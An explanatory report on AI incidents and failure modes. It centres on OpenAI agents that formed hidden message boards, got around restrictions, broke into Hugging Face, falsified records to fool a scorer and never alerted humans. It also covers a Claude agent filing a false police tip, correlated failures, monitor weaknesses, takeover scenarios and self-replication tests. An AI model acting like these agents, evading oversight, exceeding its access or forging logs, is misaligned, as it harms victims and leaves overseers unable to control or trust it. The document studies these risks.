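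On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

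Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. The seven attacking runs showed a more dangerous form of the same tendency. Seeing it in routine work weakens Anthropic's September reassurance, although each of the October cases did far less harm than the earlier attacks. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring.

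## What happened when OpenAI's agents began to act together?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, and nobody ordered the attack. The agents had no common plan when their runs began, but they made one after they found a place to leave each other messages.

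The two fullest accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and an independent investigation by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both appeared on August 26.

### A note about a missing file

OpenAI's agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. They all used the same login, and the store did not keep their activity separate. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed, but happened to leave a file there.

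Four days later, another agent in training was missing a file about proteins. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking whoever read the note to upload the file. The next day, other agents began finding notes like this and writing their own. By May 26, agents had used information from the notes to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

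OpenAI agents also communicated outside the company, on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, they started posting links there on May 24. A moderator cleaned up the posts as spam on June 2, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16. According to Fortune (2026), they were sharing tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that OpenAI told Reuters this had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach. Even if the two cases are unrelated, agents started message boards in two different places within two weeks, so the note about the protein file was probably not a fluke.

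### An alert, an outage and a restart

On June 26, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator access to the software store. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to the test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic eventually overloaded the store, which went down late on July 4. While investigating the outage, responders found that the agents had administrator access. The responders took the store offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. Testing resumed on July 7.

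According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Other employees had seen it in late May and again on June 27. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its shorter account for the public, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

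OpenAI had closed one route without changing the agents' tendency to look for others, just as the imaginary company did when it blocked second payments to a supplier. Agents were leaving messages again within about 20 hours of the new runs starting.

### From a request for help to a break-in

The new runs used ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent must capture a flag by using one particular weakness in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. As in the Claude tests, the filters that block cyberattacks in released products were off. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be unsolvable.

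Late on July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help on a shared message board. Three hours later, the board had 53 agents and 1,188 messages, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

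The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include it.

Early reports, such as one in July by Fortune (2026), described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were more interested in how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many had several motives. An AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators had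 no time to check its work in detail.

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login details and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server. At 16:07 UTC on July 11, an agent ran its own commands on one of the company's machines. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to administrative access across several clusters (groups of computers that work as one system). By the end, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its source code.

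At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that seemed most important in coordinating the attack. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, the attack had already lost most of its momentum, apparently by accident, since nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening.

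Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI prompted staff to begin shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. That same day, agents running on a different internal model had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain control of the software store. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

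### How the agents divided the work

About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

PHASEONE10841 was running low on budget when another agent arrived with the same task and a far larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to the newcomer, which became the board's main organiser. While active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Other agents directed the attack on Hugging Face, in which many participants specialised in one part of the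 job.

The agents also made rules that let them claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent with a copy announced a countdown and waited for objections before restoring the file. The rules worked less well when an agent proposed something risky and gave others about 40 seconds to object. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

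Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Other agents pressed them to go ahead for the good of the group. Many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose because the imagined scorer would disqualify them anyway. One decided that a sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero."

Wijk and colleagues credit the group effort with several results that a lone agent probably could not have achieved. For example, some agents arranged for information about the scoring process to reach the board after they had submitted their work and shut down. But the investigators couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and they found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to fool the scorer by July 13. In the attack, individual agents made the main breakthroughs, which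 others then copied and extended. Claude Mythos 5 had got into a company's live database alone, so a break-in doesn't require a group. But because hundreds of agents were sharing what they found, one agent's discovery was available to all the others almost immediately.

### Coordination without a plan

At first, the agents failed separately but for the same reasons, so the early stage was a correlated failure. Many had impossible tasks, and the software store was one of the few things they could reach, so many of them started probing it. The failure became coordinated when they noticed traces of one another there and began writing messages.

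It only takes one agent to start a board. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaving a note for others. The chance that at least one leaves a note is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. The other agents only have to find it. The earlier formula for rare failures assumes that runs are independent, but a lasting shared message can change the behaviour of every run that reads it. On July 8, agents started at least two boards, about five hours apart, and the later one attracted most of the traffic.

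Messages also stayed in the store after the agents that wrote them had stopped, so agents could cooperate without running at the same time. A later group did this on July 19, using leftover material. Ending an agent's run doesn't remove what it has left for others.

Shared training made cooperation easier. The first request for help was a short string of technical jargon, yet other agents understood it at once. People who had never met would probably have needed more explanation. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents understood it because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, within about five hours of each other.

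Training also preserved the habit, because rebuilding the store erased the messages but did not change the model's weights. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, and training had rewarded some agents that used improvised channels. When OpenAI later examined one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

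OpenAI had also trained this model specifically for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. Its models normally collaborate through an official tool, and the company believes they carried this behaviour over to situations where the tool was switched off. Because of their persistence, the agents kept working on tasks they should have abandoned. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board.

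Nobody has tested how much each of these causes contributed. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes them one at a time, and the outside investigators had agreed not to study the model's training. In early tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in released products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. If these measures reduced note-leaving as much, the chance of a board among the 20,000 imaginary agents would fall from 98 percent to about 4 percent.

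### Copies that failed to check each other

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents established on the board beforehand, more than 90 percent joined the attack. One reasoned that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents did refuse. Agents also blocked some tactics. When one asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, although the group was already using a computer it had broken into.

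No agent alerted a human. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised concerns on the message board instead.

The incident weakens the hope that other copies of a model can catch a failing one. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the model's attack, they usually recognised that the system was real. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had been reading each other's messages for days. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, and the first agent dropped its objections.

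In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified records to make it look as if they were doing one thing when they were doing another. The investigators found only small trials of this, but they warn that more ambitious forgeries would have been harder to spot. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This is more concealment than Anthropic found in its four incidents, but it isn't scheming, because the agents were only trying to pass a test. A forged log could still mislead a person who read it.

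### Limits of the outside investigation

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. The investigators mainly studied July 7 to July 13, a period the records covered well. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them.

They had agreed not to examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. They couldn't run the research model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

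The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them, a point Platformer also reported. Their figures for the number of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their account of the agents' goals.

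### Disagreement about how serious it was

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, gave the best-known severe assessment of the incident. Cotra calls it far more severe than expected and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark). The takeover Cotra has in mind would begin inside the AI company, where agents would keep a hidden group running, draw newer models into it, and gradually gain control of the company's work.

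The 50 percent is a measure of distance covered, not a probability. Cotra was comparing the incident with the cheating known six months earlier, when a lone agent might alter a test so that its own work passed. By that standard, 1,200 agents cooperating for days is a very large change. But the remaining distance could be much harder to cover, because a hidden group would have to deceive people for months, and these agents hardly tried to deceive anyone. Cotra accepts that they made little effort to hide, but worries that a future group that tried harder might give no such clear warning.

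The Peak quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as writing that agents could have set up lasting rogue copies of themselves inside OpenAI after July 12, a worse outcome that public evidence doesn't rule out. The outside investigation can't settle this, because it stopped at July 13 and the agents gained their widest access to OpenAI's systems on July 19. OpenAI says it rebuilt the affected cluster and shut down the research model and its close relatives. Patel offers no evidence that such copies exist, and his point is that nobody outside the company has ruled them out.

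Other commentators were calmer. *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (Hamiel, 2026) urged the security industry to keep things in perspective, but that was on July 23, a month before anyone outside OpenAI knew how many agents had worked together. Stratechery found the takeaways "more encouraging than people realize". Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that the roughly 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. The distinction is useful because OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks, a shared login and weaker safeguards than its customers get. Those conditions explain how the agents were able to act as they did, but not why over 90 percent of those already on the board joined in.

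OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and later paused some of its training. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did what would be a serious felony for a person. Whether it was the first depends on ordering cases by when they became public, because Claude Opus 4.6 had taken over an outside organisation's machine in January. OpenAI's narrower claim, that this was the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents, is easier to defend.

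### Fast for the victim, slow for the developer

How sudden the failure was depends on which company's records we look at.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First note on the board to OpenAI's June 27 alert | 46 days |
| June 27 alert to the first commands on a Hugging Face server | 14 days |
| First commands to administrative access across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| First commands to Hugging Face locking the agents out | About 2 days |
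| First commands to the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests | Just under 8 days |

For Hugging Face, this was a sudden failure. The agents had copied private data by the time the company shut them out. Agents had misused some Hugging Face accounts in May, but this would have been hard to tell apart from ordinary abuse of leaked passwords.

OpenAI had about two months of warning. It has since tested its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning, on records of the incident, and believes the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for, so the test shows little about how well the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure.

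The incident is therefore poor evidence that serious harm can arrive without smaller failures first. It is better evidence that a company can see those failures and carry on. The incident also doesn't show what a single instance can do alone, because the agents were uncoordinated only at the start. The agent that asked for a protein file on May 12 did no damage by itself, and someone assessing risk one run at a time could reasonably have rated its note harmless.

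## How can separate failures become one large failure?

Separate failures can add up to a large one even when the systems don't communicate or follow a plan, unlike OpenAI's agents, which combined their efforts by leaving notes on a message board. The failures may be correlated because they share a cause, such as the same weights, update or input. Or they may cascade, with one failure creating the conditions that make the next system fail.

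Suppose twelve hospitals use copies of one model to order medicines. If a bad update makes all twelve copies order a thousandth of the insulin their hospitals need, the failures have a shared cause. A cascade could instead start with one copy ordering a thousand times too much. The wholesaler runs out, and the other eleven copies, all working properly, respond to the shortage by buying every substitute they can find, until those run out too. A cap on each hospital's orders would have stopped the cascade, but it wouldn't have prevented the small orders caused by the bad update.

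### How often copies fail together

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 tasks to a pair of agents built on the same small Mistral model. The first agent did its part of each task and handed the work to the second, and both were scored by fixed rules. The first agent failed 39.4 percent of the tasks and the second failed 37.2 percent. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on 14.6 percent of the tasks, but they failed together on 36.3 percent. In nine out of ten tasks where at least one agent failed, both did.

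The handover explains some of the overlap, because bad work from the first agent gives the second a worse start. But the overlap was still about 83 percent in another arrangement, where the agents never saw each other's work.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) suggests how these results can be consistent with the large variation in one model's behaviour from run to run. In its tests of rough numerical estimates, repeated runs of one model scattered almost independently around that model's average answer to each question. But the averages were wrong, and different models tended to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 on the more robust measures. Averaging repeated runs therefore reduces the random variation but not the shared error.

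A standard formula shows how little extra copies can add. If the errors of N systems have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent systems. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Using different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it often lost the vote.

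Researchers disagree about whether choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that replacing one agent's model with a different one made joint failures less common, but that choosing the replacement from a different company did not reliably reduce them further. Their main experiment used small models on short tasks, so the exact figures may not hold for the agents that companies use today.

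In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited. The early stage of the OpenAI incident is a more recent example.

### When one failure leads to the next

Agents that work in a chain can pass mistakes to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. If all the agents run on one model, the critic probably has the same weaknesses as the planner, and these shared weaknesses can help errors spread through the chain.

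How far a cascade spreads depends on r, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If r is below 1, a single failure leads to an average total of

1 ÷ (1 − r)

failures, including the original. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. If r is above 1, the cascade may keep growing until it runs out of systems to affect. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half a failure on average, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. An operator could therefore connect its systems a little more tightly every year, see almost no change for a long time, and then have a very bad day.

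In practice, r also changes during a crisis. A hospital with a month's supply of insulin can ignore a wholesaler's mistake until it has used up that reserve.

### Christiano's sudden breakdown

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a catastrophe with both a shared cause and a cascade. It begins in training, when developers try huge numbers of variations and keep the ones that perform well. Some of the resulting systems might seek influence for its own sake, and they would perform well because good performance gets a system more responsibility.

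Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worries that many different goals would lead a system to do so, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes working systems gradually, so a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Christiano describes a scenario he calls a "correlated automation failure". Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful for years, and society comes to rely on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a local shock hits, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and a few automated systems go wrong and make the disturbance worse. Other systems now face conditions unlike anything in their training and start to fail too. Frightened people add to the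 damage. The influence-seeking systems also stop cooperating, because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the catastrophe.

Most of these steps don't require any AI system to have bad goals:

| Step | Does it need misaligned goals? |
|---|---|
| Society relies on automation that it can't do without | No |
| A war, disaster or cyberattack disrupts some systems | No |
| Other systems fail in conditions unlike their training | No |
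| People panic and ordinary incentives break down | No |
| Systems stop cooperating because they expect to gain from the collapse | Yes |
| Powerful systems that people can't remove survive the collapse | Yes |

A cascade could do enormous damage even if every system was trying to do its job. Christiano thinks the main difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident or conflict is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards. Without such systems, people might still struggle to rebuild, but nothing would be deliberately working against them.

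In the essay's comments, AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the part of the story in which AI systems act deliberately. He argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could in theory all launch coups at once but are unlikely to do so without strong ways to coordinate. Wei Dai replied that less coordination might be enough, and pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. Ngo then suggested that coordination would be difficult for AI systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

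Ngo's objection is good, but it applies only to systems that weigh what they might lose. A traffic-control agent that fails because it has never seen a city without electricity isn't making that calculation. The objection is also weaker if many of the influential systems are copies of one model, because the copies might all reach the same decision without communicating.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the systems likely to fail together are "some class of AIs produced in a certain way", not every electronic device. He also expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If the monitors belong to the same class, they could fail at the same time as the systems they monitor. Christiano thought at the time that people would probably be fine even if every system trained with deep learning turned against them at once, but he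 expected that to become less certain as AI spread.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Ordinary software has already produced sudden failures, both uncoordinated and correlated. The American trading firm Knight Capital had one on August 1, 2012. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes it in a settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

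When Knight Capital installed new code on eight servers, a technician missed one. That server still held an old trading program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old program on, so orders that the other seven servers handled correctly started the old program on the eighth. Because of a change in 2005, the program no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

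Knight's staff turned an uncoordinated failure into a correlated one while trying to repair it. At first, only one of the eight servers was failing. The staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers start running the old program too.

Knight had missed two warnings. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

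A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a widespread failure of Windows computers on July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the update. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the failure.

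CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the software, where one part was designed to take 21 inputs and another supplied only 20. Several rounds of testing missed this because the test files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. An automatic checker was also designed on the assumption that all 21 would be present. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, but the July update was the first to need the missing input. A staged release could have revealed the problem on a small number of machines, but CrowdStrike didn't release updates of this type in stages.

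### How AI agents differ from ordinary software

Like these programs, copies of an AI agent can share a hidden fault for months or years before anything triggers it. The fault can then cause damage within minutes that takes days to repair. People rushing to fix an agent could also spread the problem, as Knight's staff did.

But a shared fault in a model would probably not affect every copy in the same way. The same faulty file will crash identical computers again and again, whereas Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in only about a fifth of its runs in the AISI incident. An operator might therefore see scattered odd cases over several weeks. The damage would build more slowly than it did for CrowdStrike's customers, but the common cause would be harder to recognise.

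An agent can also respond to a repair. OpenAI's agents went back to leaving messages after the company rebuilt its software store, whereas Knight's server repeated one mistake until someone stopped it, and a crashed computer does nothing. Nobody can find and correct a fault in a model's weights the way CrowdStrike's engineers could find and correct the mismatch. A developer can go back to an older model, but it may have the same fault.

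One advantage of agents is that they sometimes notice something is wrong and stop, as Anthropic's research model did, though mostly by luck.

Knight's and CrowdStrike's customers both had functioning institutions around them, and the damage could be repaired. The two cases are strong evidence that a small shared fault can quickly cause great harm, but they provide little evidence about whether a society could suffer a failure it never recovered from.

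### Layers of defence with a shared weakness

CrowdStrike had several layers of checks, and they all missed the same thing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how to include it in a calculation. If a common cause defeats every layer with probability c, and each layer otherwise fails independently with probability q, the chance that three layers fail together is

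c + (1 − c)q³.

Suppose there are three layers and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³). Now suppose that one tenth of each layer's failures come from a common cause that makes all three fail at once. That cause occurs 1 percent of the time. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time overall if it fails independently in about 9.1 percent of the remaining cases. All three then fail together about 1.1 percent of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³). Out of 1,000 dangerous attempts, about 11 would get through instead of one.

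Adding another layer may barely help:

| Defence | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.10% |
| Three layers with one tenth of their failures shared | 1.07% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same shared weakness | 1.01% |
| The same three, plus an independent layer that fails half the time | 0.54% |
| The same three, plus an independent layer that fails 10% of the time | 0.11% |

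An independent layer that works only half the time is more useful here than one that works 90 percent of the time but shares the other layers' weakness. A company that tested each layer separately would rank them the wrong way round, because the second would score far higher.

The physicists reduce common causes of failure by making their safeguards work in different ways. For example, they can detect a cooling failure from flow, pressure or temperature, and a separate safety system can then cut the power. AI monitors often depend on the same things as the agents they watch, and Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's Claude-based monitors. A fixed limit on how much data can leave a network may be crude, but an agent can't get past it with a persuasive argument.

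### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Developers also use several techniques to train a model to behave well, hoping that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) considers seven techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail, and finds that most of the techniques share weaknesses.

The three that are easiest to add to current training methods overlap almost completely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers. In a variant, another AI scores them. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail if:

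- AI capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human ability
- models learn to fake good behaviour early in training
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general
- checking a task is about as hard as doing it
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The two techniques that don't rely directly on human scores could also fail if AI systems collude.

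Dung and Mai find the combination of debate and representation engineering more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, which may expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns of activity inside a model, and Dung and Mai think it would withstand most of the conditions that defeat debate. The main gap is that neither technique ensures that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Of the seven techniques, only the proposed "Scientist AI", which would answer questions without acting in the world, avoids that problem. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies have little reason to build it.

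These are reasoned judgements, not experimental results, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some of the judgements are uncertain even within the paper. In their table, Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as having no problems with deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a weakness without always failing together. For example, a deceptive model might fool human raters on one occasion and an AI rater on another. Researchers therefore can't get a value for c from the analysis, but it gives them a good idea of where to look for common causes.

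### The costs of diversity

Using different models and suppliers is the obvious protection against a shared cause. CrowdStrike's update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so an organisation that used some of these alongside Windows could have kept part of its work going.

But a mixture creates more untested combinations. Three kinds of agent can interact in three pairs, while ten kinds can interact in 45, not counting interactions among three or more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research arguing that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. It adds that no single party can put the necessary protections in place. A power company can test its own agents, for example, but it can't test how they will react to a cloud provider's.

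*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* illustrates the danger with a fictional disaster in July 2028. After a minor bug at a large internet provider, companies' agents automatically rent servers elsewhere. Agents at other cloud firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Some companies switch to their own servers, and the extra demand for electricity leads agents at power utilities to impose blackouts. Self-driving cars then stop and block ambulances. The story isn't evidence that such a chain of events is likely. But every agent in it does what its owner intended, and using a different model at each firm wouldn't have prevented the disaster.

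Diversity is therefore most useful in systems that check other systems, because a separate checker removes a shared weakness and adds few new interactions. The twelve hospitals could reasonably keep one well-tested model for all their orders, as long as a simple program held back any order far above or below the usual amount. That program would have caught both the bad update and the order that emptied the wholesaler's shelves.

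## Could one failing system cause a catastrophe by itself?

In a cascade, one agent's mistake becomes a disaster only because other systems react badly to it. A far more capable AI might cause a catastrophe by itself if it escaped and could hack computers, persuade people, earn money, copy itself and hide, even if every other copy of the model kept working normally.

In September 2026, Anthropic researchers warned publicly that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes one of them, Jacob Coxon, as writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Their warning doesn't explain how a single system could do this, and the argument that one system could do it depends on several separate steps.

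### An exercise that ended in defeat

Krueger has described a scenario exercise he attended in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials. It was based on *AI 2027*, a fictional account of very rapid AI progress. In the exercise, an AI went rogue so openly that the players had about as clear a warning as possible. They shut down AI around the world and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

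When the game ended, the players looked at their position, and most agreed that the hidden AI would probably find some way to outmanoeuvre everyone else, by hacking, by manipulating people or by a method none of them had thought of. They predicted this defeat without acting it out.

A game like this can expose a bad plan. The players relied on an order that took months to carry out, and they switched off the AI systems that might have helped them find the hidden one. Both would be problems in a real emergency. But a game can't show that a hidden AI would win, because the people in the room decide what it can do.

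The research organisation RAND has run 52 sessions of similar crisis games, and its researcher Rich Girven says their goal is preparedness, not prediction. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a single scenario, in which players advise the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Krueger describes only one game, but repeating a scenario helps to separate problems that any group would face from choices that one group happened to make.

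### What a lone system would have to do

A lone system would have to escape, survive, gain resources and overcome whoever tried to stop it.

To escape and survive a shutdown, an AI has to copy its weights onto hardware that its developer doesn't control. It then has to keep that hardware running without attracting attention, which is difficult for a large model that needs many expensive chips. The Claude instances that attacked real companies in 2026 had reached the internet, but they were still running on machines that Anthropic could switch off, so none of them could have continued after its run ended.

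A failing AI system could do more with more resources, but acquiring them could expose it. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that hiding, self-improvement and gathering resources interfere with each other. A large training run makes an AI easier to notice, as does accumulating money, computers and allies. But an AI that doesn't improve itself has no advantage over its rivals. It could alternate between the three tasks, but that takes time, and AI companies would be improving their own models openly and with far more computing power. The post compares a rogue AI to a start-up that also has to hide its owners and its final goals.

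One reader replied that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since several small AI companies have published nothing about theirs. The post's author answered that data centres presumably know who their customers are. Both points seem right. A company can keep its methods secret because it has a legal identity and can sign a contract, while a rogue AI would need a false identity or a human partner.

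The conflict between these tasks matters most when other developers keep working. In Krueger's exercise, the players had stopped everyone else, so the hidden AI could work slowly. The shutdown also left it without servers to spread to, at least until people turned them back on.

A rogue AI might do better by not escaping. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* describes a rogue AI's main competitor as an AI that pretends to be loyal and helps a company's owner gain power. Such a system would get computers, money and legal protection without having to hide. The danger would still come from one system, but searching the internet for an escaped copy would not find it.

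### How copying turns one failure into many

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test of whether AI agents could break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Two open Qwen models succeeded in 6 to 33 percent. A successful copy could repeat the process on another machine.

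In a Palisade simulator that extends these results to an unlimited supply of targets, Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours, or one doubling about every 53 minutes if growth was steady. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers call this an upper limit. The test machines had weak defences, and the agents were told which ones to attack. The test measured whether agents could copy a model when asked, not whether they would choose to.

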